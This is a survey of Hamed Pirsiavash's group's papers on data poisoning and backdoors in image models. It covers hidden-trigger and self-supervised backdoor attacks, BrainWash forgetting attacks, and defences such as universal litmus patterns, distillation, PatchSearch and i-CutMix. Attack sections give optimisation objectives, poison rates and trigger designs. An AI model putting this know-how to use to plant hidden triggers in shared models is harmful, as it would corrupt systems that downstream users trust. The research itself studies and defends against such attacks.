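# Hamed Pirsiavash's Lab on Data Poisoning and the Security of Learned Representations

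## The group and its argument about uncurated web data

Data poisoning means changing some of the data that somebody else will use to train a machine learning model, so that the trained model misbehaves. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Between 2019 and 2024, the computer vision researcher Hamed Pirsiavash and a changing group of co-authors published a series of papers on poisoning and backdoor attacks on image models and defences against them. A concern in most of this work is that image models now learn from huge collections of internet pictures that nobody has looked through.

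Pirsiavash is an associate professor of computer science at the University of California, Davis. His UC Davis profile lists self-supervised representation learning and the adversarial robustness of deep models as his interests. According to his AIFS biography, he earned his PhD at the University of California, Irvine, and was previously a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and an associate professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC).

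### The papers

The series began in June 2019 with *Universal Litmus Patterns*, a defence against backdoors. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of image networks, about half of them with backdoors, and used them to build a quick test for whether a network of unknown origin has one. Soheil Kolouri of HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, and Aniruddha Saha of UMBC contributed equally.

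Later in 2019, a team entirely at UMBC, again with Saha as lead author, introduced a clean-label attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020). The poisoned images carry correct labels and show no visible trigger, so a person checking the data would probably pass them. Saha also led the paper at the centre of the group's argument, *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), which applied the attack to models that learn without any labels. Its authors were split between UMBC and Davis, Pirsiavash's new university.

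In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), lead author Akshayvarun Subramanya of UMBC, Saha and colleagues tried existing attacks on vision transformers, a newer kind of network that reads an image as a sequence of patches, and proposed a defence suited to them. Soroush Abbasi Koohpayegani, a co-author of both the 2021 and 2022 papers, lists Pirsiavash as his PhD adviser on his homepage.

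Two papers followed in 2023. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchSearch, a program that looks for poisoned images in a training set and removes them. Ajinkya Tejankar of Davis led the work while he was an intern at Meta AI, with five co-authors from the company. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) came out in November and appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024. Ali Abbasi of Vanderbilt University was its lead author, and Kolouri, by then also at Vanderbilt, was a co-author. The paper used poisoning without a trigger to make a model that learns one task after another forget the earlier ones.

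The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the software company SAP funded the two 2019 papers. The same three and the US Air Force funded the 2021 and 2022 papers. PatchSearch (2023) acknowledges support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and from NSF, NIST, Shell and Oracle. The same contract number is listed under the Air Force in 2021 and 2022 and under DARPA in 2023, so at least part of the military funding for the three papers came from one grant. Since 2024, the group has worked mostly on making models smaller, distilling large training sets into small ones, and image segmentation, according to the CSAuthors publication list *Hamed Pirsiavash*.

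### One image, from a website to a classifier

An attacker might paste a small square of blurred colours somewhere on a photograph of a Rottweiler, one of the classes that the group attacked, and post the result to a photo-sharing site. The square is the trigger, and "Rottweiler" is the target category, the class that the attacker wants a model to predict whenever an image contains the square. Apart from the square, the photograph is an ordinary picture of a Rottweiler, and it has no label that could be wrong.

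Later, a script downloads public images in bulk to make a training set, including the photograph and any others the attacker has managed to get in. The poison rate is the fraction of the training set made up of the attacker's images. The people who ran the script then train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation, or features) for use in other tasks. Because the images have no labels, they use self-supervised learning (SSL), in which the training task comes from the data itself. The group mostly attacked exemplar-based SSL methods, such as MoCo v2 and BYOL. These methods make two altered copies of each image, for instance by random cropping, and train the encoder to give both copies similar representations.

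Both copies of the Rottweiler photograph may well contain the square. The square is easy for the encoder to detect because it hardly varies from picture to picture, whereas dogs vary a great deal. It also appears only with Rottweilers, so the encoder places the square and Rottweilers close together. Saha and colleagues favour this explanation, though they offer it as a hypothesis.

The finished encoder might then be used by a company that has never seen the web images and wants to sort photographs but has few labelled examples. The company uses the encoder to train a downstream classifier, a simple classifier that takes the encoder's output as its input and needs only a small labelled dataset. In the group's main experiments, this dataset was clean and 1% of the size of the original training set, or roughly a dozen images per class. The company tests the classifier on ordinary photographs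 and finds no problems. But when the attacker pastes the square onto a picture of an ambulance, the classifier labels it "Rottweiler".

Misclassifying a photo of a dog is harmless, but the papers also give a harmful example, in which a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian when a trigger is in front of its camera. This example only illustrates the stakes, since all the experiments used collections of still images.

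### BadNets and the two routes of attack

The group's papers all build on earlier work on neural network backdoors from New York University, *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. In *BadNets*, the user accepts a network made by someone else only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker looks for weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that meet this threshold but give a different output from an honestly trained network whenever the trigger is present. Since the validation set contains no triggers, a good score on it is no evidence against a backdoor.

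Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when someone put a sticker on it. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. They then retrained a backdoored US network on Swedish signs, and the backdoor partly survived. Accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture.

The attacker in BadNets runs the training and can change the images, labels and training settings, or write the weights by hand, so poisoned data is just a convenient tool. The hidden-trigger paper cites BadNets for its threat model but describes a much weaker attacker, who only supplies data while the victim does the training. Most of the group's later attacks assume this weaker attacker. That makes their results worrying, because far more people can post a photograph than can train another organisation's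 model.

Saha and colleagues begin the 2021 paper by naming two ways an attacker can plant a backdoor. The attacker can leave poisoned images in public for a victim to collect, which requires no control over the training and no knowledge of the network's design or settings. The attacker can also train a poisoned model and share its weights. A victim who collected poisoned images can search them, as PatchSearch does, but someone who downloads weights usually has no training data to search, which is why Kolouri and colleagues designed a test that needs only the network's outputs.

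The routes can also combine. A laboratory might train an encoder on scraped images and release it without knowing that it contains a backdoor. Everyone who builds on the encoder then takes on a supply-chain risk, meaning one that enters through data, weights or code obtained from others. *BrainWash* fits the division less neatly. Its poison arrives as data, but the attacker also needs a copy of the victim's current model and the data for the next task, which is a demanding requirement.

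### The argument in five premises

The 2021 paper makes its case in running prose, and Tejankar and colleagues restate it in 2023. Taken apart, it has five premises:

1. People value SSL because it can learn from unlabelled images off the web.
2. Inspecting those images costs about as much as labelling them, so nobody inspects them.
3. Anyone can publish images where scraping scripts will collect them.
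4. A small share of poisoned images is enough to plant a backdoor.
5. One encoder serves many downstream tasks, so a single backdoor can reach many classifiers.

If all five hold, someone with no access to a laboratory can plant hidden behaviour in products the laboratory does not know about. The argument comes from co-authored papers on the security of image models and is not evidence of any wider position Pirsiavash holds on AI risk or AI policy.

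The group did not need to test its first premise, because Facebook's researchers had just done so. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021), Goyal, Caron and colleagues trained SEER, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a billion random images from public Instagram posts. It reached 84.2% accuracy, one point above the best previous self-supervised model, and the team presented this as confirmation that SSL works outside carefully assembled research datasets. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) describes the images as a completely random subset with no filtering or curation, unlike an earlier Instagram dataset of 3.6 billion images selected by hashtag. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports on larger SEER models, whose performance on wildlife photographs rose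 with model size. The ability to use uncurated data was therefore part of the method's appeal.

SEER is also the group's example for the second premise. "We are sure that nobody has inspected" the billion images, Saha and colleagues write. They offer no evidence for this, but it is plausible, since one person looking at one image per second would need almost 32 years without a break. However, they assume that a human has to do the inspecting. The triggers in the 2021 attack are plainly visible squares, and a program could find them without labeling anything. The group's later PatchSearch is such a program, which weakens the premise, at least for triggers of that kind. The hidden-trigger attack of 2019 depends less on the premise, because its poisoned images are meant to go unnoticed even when a human inspects them.

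The group assumes the third premise throughout. In its experiments, the researchers put the poisoned images into the training set themselves instead of posting them on a public site for a scraper to find. A script that downloads public Instagram photographs will probably download some from malicious accounts, but it is harder to say how many. An attacker cannot choose which pictures enter a random sample like SEER's, and if the script takes one public photograph in a hundred, the attacker has to post about a hundred for each one wanted in the set. Saha and colleagues suggest that groups of attackers could coordinate to post more. Other researchers have since studied how vulnerable real web datasets are to this kind of poisoning.

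The group put most of its experimental effort into the fourth premise. In the main experiment of 2021, a poison rate of 0.5% was enough to plant a working backdoor, but at 0.05% the effect had almost disappeared. The dataset was ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 classes from the standard labelled collection ImageNet, with about 127,000 training images. A rate of 0.5% therefore meant some 650 poisoned images, half of all the images in the target category. The same share of SEER's data would be five million images. Saha and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share, and that a few hundred might be enough even in a much larger collection, but they did not test this at that scale. The group's argument is about uncurated data, while its evidence comes from ImageNet, which Goyal and colleagues call "highly curated", and the papers say little about this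 mismatch. In ImageNet-100, a class such as Rottweiler makes up about 1% of the images, a proportion that nobody has arranged in a random collection of Instagram photographs.

The fifth premise has partial support. In the 2021 experiments, the downstream classifiers sorted images into the same 100 classes that the encoder had trained on, which favors the attacker. Tejankar and colleagues instead added 700 poisoned pictures from one category of Food101, a dataset of dishes, to ImageNet-100, trained an encoder on the mixture and then built a food classifier on top. The classifier wrongly assigned about 3,127 of 5,000 triggered test images of other dishes to the target dish, up from 28. A backdoor can therefore affect a task other than the one the encoder's main training data represents. But the attacker in this test knew the downstream task and chose the target to suit it, and the classifier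 had a class for that target. The claim that one backdoor would disturb many unrelated classifiers at once is an extrapolation from these results.

*BrainWash* extends the concern about poisoned data from the first training run to every later update. Abbasi and colleagues point out that developers keep improving large models with recent web data, often without revisiting the old data, and that each new batch gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. Their experiments used small image benchmarks and an attacker who had the victim's model. They show that a poisoned update can make such a model forget what it learned earlier, but they don't test whether an outsider could get the poison into the update through the web.

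## Experiments that plant poisoned images

### Poisons with correct labels and no visible trigger

A person who looks through BadNets training data can find the poisoned images because they carry a visible trigger and a wrong label. In the hidden-trigger paper of 2019, Saha and colleagues removed both clues. Their victim downloads a pretrained network, freezes all of it except the last layer, and trains that layer on new images, some of which come from the attacker. The attacker picks a source category, such as slot machines, and a target category, such as Australian terriers, and wants the finished classifier to label an image of a slot machine as a terrier whenever the trigger is on it.

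To make a poisoned image z, the attacker takes a photograph t of a terrier and a photograph s̃ of a slot machine with the trigger pasted on. An optimisation program then adjusts the pixels of z to

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² while keeping ‖z − t‖∞ < 16.

Here f(z) stands for the features that the frozen part of the network computes from z, so the first expression measures how different the two images are in the network's representation. The condition keeps every pixel value in z within 16 levels of its value in t, on a scale of 0 to 255. The resulting image looks like a terrier to a person, but its features are close to those of a slot machine image with the trigger.

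The last layer receives features rather than pixels. The poisoned images are labelled "terrier", but their features lie in the same region as those of slot machines with the trigger, so training shifts the layer's boundary to put that region on the terrier side. When the attacker later pastes the trigger onto a slot machine, the image's features fall in that region and the classifier labels it "terrier", although no training image contained the trigger. A single poison might work only for one photograph with the trigger in one place, so Saha and colleagues optimised many poisons together against a changing set of source images and trigger positions.

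In the main experiment, they trained a classifier to tell two categories apart for each of ten random pairs from ImageNet, adding 100 poisons to the 800 clean images of the target category. The trigger covered less than 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean test images was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% when they trained without poisons. On source images with the trigger, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, so the classifier put more than half of them in the target category. The same number of BadNets poisons brought accuracy down to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

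The attack is easiest against a classifier with two categories, because any misclassified source image goes to the target category. With 400 poisoned images, a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet categories assigned 36% of the triggered source images to the target category, and with 1,000 poisoned images it assigned 63%. The attack also succeeds more often when the trigger has to work on only one source category. In a 20-category classifier, the success rate was 69% for a single source category and 31% when the trigger had to work on images of all the other categories.

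Saha and colleagues then tried to find their own poisons with spectral signatures, a detector that looks for training images whose features are statistical outliers in their class. They gave the detector the category to search and had it discard 135 images per pair. It discarded none of the 100 poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

The attack works only if the victim keeps the features that the attacker optimised against. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer to 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three. The attack's success also depends on the network. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several attacks in a common framework and measured 69% success for the hidden-trigger attack in a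 set-up close to one of the originals. Success was as low as 18% against ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the AlexNet variant in the original test.

The attack fails if the victim trains a network from scratch, because there are no fixed features to target. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and trained three kinds of network on it from random starting weights. The 2019 method succeeded on 4.09% of triggered images on average, while their own method, also called Sleeper Agent, succeeded on 80.47%.

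Sleeper Agent keeps the hidden trigger but matches gradients instead of features. Gradients determine the direction in which a training step moves the network's weights. The attacker alters the poisons until the step they cause points the same way as a step that would teach the network to misclassify triggered images. Since the right direction changes during training, the attacker periodically retrains a stand-in network on the poisons and adjusts them again. On ImageNet, this reached 44% success with 0.05% of the images (roughly 650) poisoned, so the earlier failure in training from scratch was due to the 2019 method, not to hidden triggers in general. On CIFAR-10, however, success averaged only about 30% when the attacker's stand-in was a single network of a different design from the victim's.

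In the original experiments, the 2019 method worked about as well on random pairs of categories as on hand-picked ones, with accuracy on triggered images falling to 43.7% and 42.8% respectively. These results contradict another claim by Souri and colleagues, that the method works only on hand-picked pairs.

### Poisoning an encoder that learns without labels

For self-supervised learning, the group returned to visible triggers, assuming that nobody inspects the images. In the 2021 paper, Saha and colleagues pasted a 50-by-50-pixel trigger at random positions on half the images of one ImageNet-100 category, poisoning about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. They trained encoders on this data with six self-supervised methods, added downstream classifiers, and repeated the experiment with ten combinations of target category and trigger.

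They measured success by counting false positives, meaning test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target category. The test set has 50 images in each of 100 classes, so 4,950 images outside the target category can become false positives. When the target was the Rottweiler and the training method was BYOL, the classifier labelled 32 of the triggered images as Rottweilers with a clean encoder and 966 with the poisoned one, an attack success rate of about 20%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was slightly higher with the poisoned encoder.

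The table gives averages over the ten combinations. Accuracy is that of the clean encoder on ordinary images.

| SSL method | Accuracy | False positives on triggered images, clean encoder | Same, poisoned encoder | Share of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 60% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 59% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 19% | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20% | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
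| MAE | 64% | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

The number of false positives varied widely by target. With BYOL, the attack produced 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 3,682 when it was a gas mask.

MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF are the exemplar-based methods. The others train the network on different tasks. In Jigsaw, it puts shuffled tiles of an image in order; in RotNet, it works out how far an image has been turned; and in masked autoencoders (MAE), it fills in missing parts of an image. Saha and colleagues suspect that the exemplar-based methods are vulnerable because they train the network to represent two copies of each image similarly.

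Jigsaw and RotNet are weak evidence for this, because they produced poor encoders. A network that has learned little about images may not have learned the backdoor either. Tejankar and colleagues later reported results consistent with this explanation, from tests of a poisoned BYOL encoder at several points during its training, with the Rottweiler as the target. The encoder produced 73 false positives when its clean accuracy was 27%, and 3,145 when its accuracy had reached 53%.

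MAE is better evidence, since its accuracy was the highest of the six. However, Saha and colleagues retrained the whole MAE network on the labelled images, while for the other methods they trained only a simple classifier on top. Tejankar and colleagues later tested such retraining on a backdoored vision transformer, the kind of network used for MAE, that had been trained with MoCo v3, an exemplar-based method. False positives fell from 1,708 to 685. That is still far more than 82, so retraining probably explains only part of MAE's resistance.

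### How the trigger becomes tied to the category

The group uses the Rottweiler example to explain the attack by co-occurrence, since the square appears only with Rottweilers. A simpler rival explanation is that random cropping sometimes cuts the square out of one copy of an image and leaves it in the other. Training then pulls the representations of the two copies together, and this alone might teach the encoder to associate the square with Rottweilers.

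Saha and colleagues tested the rival explanation by training MoCo v2 so that, for each poisoned picture, one copy came from the version with the trigger and the other from the clean original. If that explanation were right, the attack should have worked at least as well as before, but false positives dropped from 461 to 52. They also added images from random categories with the trigger in both copies, to give the encoder a reason to learn what the square looks like, but this did not help, and there were 47 false positives.

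Another experiment supports this. When the group put the trigger on 5% of all training images regardless of category, ten times as many as in the main attack, accuracy on triggered test images was only about five points lower than with a clean encoder. The square appeared across categories, so the encoder did not learn to associate it with any one of them.

These controls are evidence against the rival explanation, at least for poisons of this design, but they don't show that co-occurrence is an efficient way to plant a backdoor. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, call co-occurrence "fragile". In their analysis, earlier attacks tie the trigger to the target but don't suppress the rest of the picture, so in a triggered photograph of a panda, the panda's features can outweigh the trigger's.

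Each of their poisoned images therefore places two photographs side by side, one of the target category and one of an unrelated object with the trigger on it. Random cropping can then produce one copy that shows the target and another that shows the trigger on the unrelated object. Training pulls the representations of the two copies together, which teaches the encoder to ignore the unrelated object when the trigger is present.

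Noisy Alignment puts the trigger in only one of the two copies, as did the 2021 control that failed. Both copies in that control showed a Rottweiler, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the square. The copies in Noisy Alignment have no object in common, which is probably why the trigger in one copy is enough, though neither team tested the comparison.

With about 650 poisons in ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment reached 84.8% success on MoCo v2, against 50.9% for the 2021 attack in the same tests. On BYOL the two attacks were nearly equal, at 71.4% and 70.2%. The new attack still needs the trigger and the target to appear in one picture and random cropping to separate them. When Chen and colleagues turned random cropping off, success fell from 82.3% to 0.9%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 36.1%, so disabling cropping would hardly be a practical defence.

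The 50.9% is surprisingly high. The original paper's 461 false positives on MoCo v2 amount to 9.3%, and Tejankar and colleagues got 14.2% when they repeated the attack. The encoder that Chen and colleagues poisoned was considerably more accurate than the other two (68% on clean images against 50%), which again suggests that better encoders pick up the backdoor more readily. Because the rates vary this much, a success rate for this attack is hard to interpret without the details of the training.

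The dataset also matters. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-tested six attacks on SSL and found that the 2021 attack depends heavily on image resolution, while Noisy Alignment transfers better across datasets and training methods. They also found that triggered images had similar representations whatever they originally showed, even when few were classified as the target category. So the encoder seems to learn the trigger quite reliably but often fails to link it to the target.

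### Smaller doses, larger datasets and a different task

The 2021 attack is stronger when a larger share of the images is poisoned. When Saha and colleagues poisoned every image of the target category, or 1% of ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 averaged 1,683 false positives, more than three times as many as when they poisoned 0.5%. The effect almost disappeared at 0.05%, or about 65 images.

They also attacked the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images. Poisoning all the Rottweiler images, 0.1% of the training set, produced 1,013 false positives, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. The success rate was about 2% of the 49,950 eligible test images, lower than with the larger dose on ImageNet-100, although the number of false positives was similar.

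About 1,300 poisons, twice as many as in the main experiment, had a much lower success rate in a dataset ten times the size. This result is relevant to the group's suggestion that a few hundred poisons might be enough in a much larger collection, and it does not support the idea that the number of poisons matters more than their share. The comparison is rough, because it rests on one target category, Rottweilers, and the trigger pushed images towards dogs in general. The five classes that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds, so the count for Rottweilers alone understates the effect. The percentage of poison is not a safe guide either. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that, in attacks on ordinary labelled training, the same percentage can have very different effects in datasets of different sizes.

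In these experiments, the encoder and the downstream classifier dealt with the same categories. Tejankar and colleagues removed that overlap in their Food101 test, which produced an average of 3,127 false positives across four dishes, ranging from 2,158 for panna cotta to 4,317 for devilled eggs. The average fell to 32 after the group's PatchSearch defence removed suspect images and a new encoder was trained on the rest, close to the 28 of a clean encoder.

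The success rate of about 63% is higher than in most of the ImageNet-100 experiments, possibly because of the experiment's design. The 700 poisoned pictures were the entire training set for the dish, and ImageNet-100 is not a food dataset, so the encoder had probably seen almost no pictures of the dish without the square. On the open web, an attacker's pictures would be mixed with other people's photographs of devilled eggs, which would probably make the attack less effective.

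### Making a model forget

*BrainWash* attacks continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, here without revisiting the old data. Training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks relied on, so accuracy on those tasks drops, often severely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Abbasi and colleagues attacked methods that try to prevent it by estimating which weights matter most for the old tasks and penalising changes to them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a classic example.

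The attacker wants to add noise to the new task's images that makes the model forget as much as possible, but has none of the old images needed to measure forgetting. The attacker therefore first reconstructs substitutes from the model itself. A program adjusts artificial images until the model assigns them to the old classes, with added constraints to keep them roughly like natural pictures. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the attack worked about as well with these substitutes as with the real old data.

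The second step is a nested optimisation. It searches for noise that will make a model trained on the noisy images do badly on the reconstructed ones. Simulating the victim's whole training run for every candidate noise pattern would take too much computation, so Abbasi and colleagues approximated it with a single training step. They did not need to know which continual learning method the victim used.

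They measured the damage as backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to after it learned the final task. A negative number means forgetting. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and EWC as the victim's method, backward transfer was -5.2 points when the last task was clean, -12.2 with random noise of the same maximum strength as the attack, and -29.1 with the attack.

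That last figure belongs to an attacker the paper calls "reckless", who does not care whether the victim notices. Accuracy on the new task fell from 68.3% to 25.5%, which anyone who checked would see. A "cautious" attacker, who also tries to preserve the new task, got -24.7, but accuracy on the new task still fell to 42.2%. The noise was also strong, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 pixel levels. This was nearly five times the hidden-trigger attack's limit. At a limit of 0.1, the reckless attack on EWC reached only -12.6, although random noise at that strength did almost nothing.

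The result is not consistent across methods. Against RWALK, at the higher noise limit, random noise caused more forgetting on CIFAR-100 (-25.5) than the reckless attack did (-21.6), though the cautious attack caused the most (-32.5). Later work such as *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) studies the opposite kind of damage, poisoning one task so that the model learns the following ones badly.

The attacker's first step, reconstructing the old data, requires the victim's current weights. In the main experiments, the attacker also alters every image of the new task. This takes far more access than leaving photographs on the web for a scraper. In one test, Abbasi and colleagues poisoned fewer images, down to a tenth of those in the last task, and report that the attack still caused forgetting, though less of it.

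## Experiments that detect or remove backdoors

The group's defences differ mainly in what the defender has access to, from only a finished model to a whole training set. Each defence also requires the defender to know or assume something in advance. Most assume that the trigger is a small patch, and later attackers have exploited this assumption.

### A finished model and nothing else

Kolouri and colleagues developed a test for downloaded models that uses a handful of artificial images called universal litmus patterns. The defender feeds these images into a suspect network, and a small classifier uses the outputs to label the network clean or corrupted.

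To make the patterns, they first trained many networks with and without backdoors, so that they knew the right answer for each. They passed M patterns, z₁ to z_M, through each network fₙ, which gives one score per class for each pattern. The classifier h takes all these scores together and estimates the probability that the network has a backdoor. Training adjusts the pixels of the patterns and the weights of the classifier at the same time, to

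minimise Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ).

Here cₙ is the right answer for network n, and L is the penalty for a wrong one. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern comes to combine many trigger-like shapes, to which a backdoored network responds strongly.

They ran the test on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks of each type. They put ten of 20 small square triggers in the networks used to learn the patterns and the other ten in the networks used for testing, so every backdoor in the test had a trigger that hadn't been used to learn the patterns.

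The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the method rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Five patterns scored 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.88 or 0.96 on traffic signs, depending on the type of network. Five images of random noise scored 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.50 to 0.68 elsewhere, so learning the patterns matters on harder data. The group's simplified version of Neural Cleanse, an existing method that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each pair of classes, scored 0.74 on traffic signs. It took about half an hour per network, compared with 20 milliseconds for the patterns.

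The patterns also worked on networks of randomly varied depth and width, though less well when the test networks came from a different architectural family. Patterns learned on seven-pixel triggers and tested on five-pixel ones had an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. Every backdoor used a small square to make the network misclassify images from one source class as one target class, so the unseen triggers were also squares.

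The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target category, but does need many example networks for the same task. Producing these would take a lot of compute for self-supervised encoders. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* to MNTD, a related defence that learns from about 4,096 example networks. The test would also need some redesign because an encoder outputs features instead of class scores.

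Kolouri and colleagues then gave an attacker full access to the patterns and the classifier, and the attacker trained backdoored networks that passed the test. The outputs of these networks still differed from those of both clean and ordinary backdoored networks, so a retrained classifier might catch them. Even so, a defender would have to keep the patterns secret, which makes them hard to use as a public standard.

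### A poisoned encoder and some clean images

A defender who also has some trustworthy images can try to remove a backdoor without first checking whether one exists. In the 2021 paper, Saha and colleagues did this by distillation, which means training a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. They trained the student only on clean images, which don't contain the trigger, so it should not learn the teacher's response to the trigger.

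Distillation normally copies a classifier's output probabilities, which an encoder does not have, so the group used CompRess, its earlier method for encoders. For each image, CompRess compares the teacher's representation with those of randomly chosen other images, called anchors, and converts the similarities into a probability distribution. The student learns to produce the same distribution.

The test used MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with 1% of the images poisoned. The clean images came from the same dataset.

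| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | False positives on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
| Distilled with 25% clean data | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distilled with 10% clean data | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distilled with 5% clean data | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |

Even the smallest clean set, at 5%, removed nearly all of the backdoor, but the student became a poor encoder. It classified triggered images less accurately than the poisoned encoder had, although its mistakes no longer favoured the target category. To use the 25% set, a defender would have to check about 32,000 images or obtain them from a trusted source. Distillation does not require the defender to guess what the trigger looks like, but the group tested it only on square patches.

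A defender with clean labelled images can instead retrain the whole encoder on the downstream task. Tejankar and colleagues found that this still left 685 false positives. A higher learning rate could erase more of the backdoor, but also more of what the encoder had learned. The defender would also have to store a separate encoder for every task, losing much of the benefit of a shared one.

### A poisoned training set and no trusted data

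PatchSearch is for a defender who has the training images but no labels and no clean subset. It relies on the trigger's strength: a patch that can drag almost any picture towards the target category should give itself away when pasted onto other pictures. Tejankar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train an encoder on the suspect data and group the images into 1,000 clusters by their representations. Poisoned images tend to end up together.
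2. For a given image, they use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions with most influence on a classifier's output, and cut out the strongest 60-by-60-pixel patch. Grad-CAM needs classes, so the clusters stand in for them.
3. They paste the patch onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the cluster of the image it came from. This count is the image's poison score.
4. They score two random images from each cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters remain. This takes in only about 6% of the dataset.
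5. They paste the 20 highest-scoring patches onto training images and train a small classifier to tell the patched images from the rest. They then run it on the whole dataset, delete everything it flags, and train a new encoder on what is left.

In the three settings where the paper reports detection rates, the last classifier found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images. Its precision was 48% to 59%, so roughly half of the deleted images were clean. This did little harm because the deletions came to less than 2% of the dataset. Around a dozen poisoned images remained, and the 2021 attack had already almost stopped working with about 65.

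Tejankar and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, i-CutMix, which changes the training but not the dataset. It pastes a random crop from one training image onto another and teaches the encoder to treat the result as a mixture of the two, in proportion to their areas. This makes a small patch an unreliable predictor of the rest of the image. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet-100 for each defence. ViT-B is a standard vision transformer.

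| Encoder and poison rate | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

PatchSearch and i-CutMix work well together because PatchSearch removes most of the poison and i-CutMix weakens the effect of what remains. i-CutMix also raised clean accuracy by about five points for the MoCo encoders, though hardly at all for BYOL. For i-CutMix to work, the pasted crop has to come from a real image. With the Rottweiler as the target, i-CutMix cut false positives from 1,412 to 268, but pasting a black box instead left 1,333 and random noise left 1,480.

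Saha and colleagues had tested distillation on a 1% MoCo v2 attack. On the same attack, PatchSearch left 50 false positives and kept clean accuracy at 49.4%, compared with 38 false positives and 44.6% accuracy for distillation with 25% clean data. PatchSearch therefore protects almost as well, produces a much better encoder, and needs no trusted images.

The search's main weakness is that it can find a backdoor only if the encoder has learned it well. On ResNet-18 with MoCo v2, only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were really poisoned. The attack was too weak for the search to detect reliably, but it still succeeded on 14% of triggered images. Tejankar and colleagues addressed this by filtering the data with ViT-B and MoCo v3, which are easier to backdoor, and then training the MoCo v2 encoder on the filtered set. For the same reason, the encoder used in the search has to be trained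 without i-CutMix. A defender therefore has to train two models, the first of them deliberately vulnerable. The search itself takes about 1.5 hours, compared with 16 for training ViT-B.

A defender also cannot tell from the number of deletions whether an attack took place. PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from a clean dataset, more than from any poisoned dataset in the detection tests. Accuracy fell only slightly. Someone would have to look at the top-ranked images to know whether they contained a trigger.

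The defender does not need to know the trigger's exact size. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several patch sizes and choosing the one for which the poison scores vary most relative to their average. This worked for triggers 75 and 100 pixels wide, up to twice the original width. PatchSearch also reduced false positives from 1,997 to 42 when the attacker pasted five triggers on each poisoned image. The method relies on two stated assumptions, that the trigger is a patch and that it is smaller than the objects of interest.

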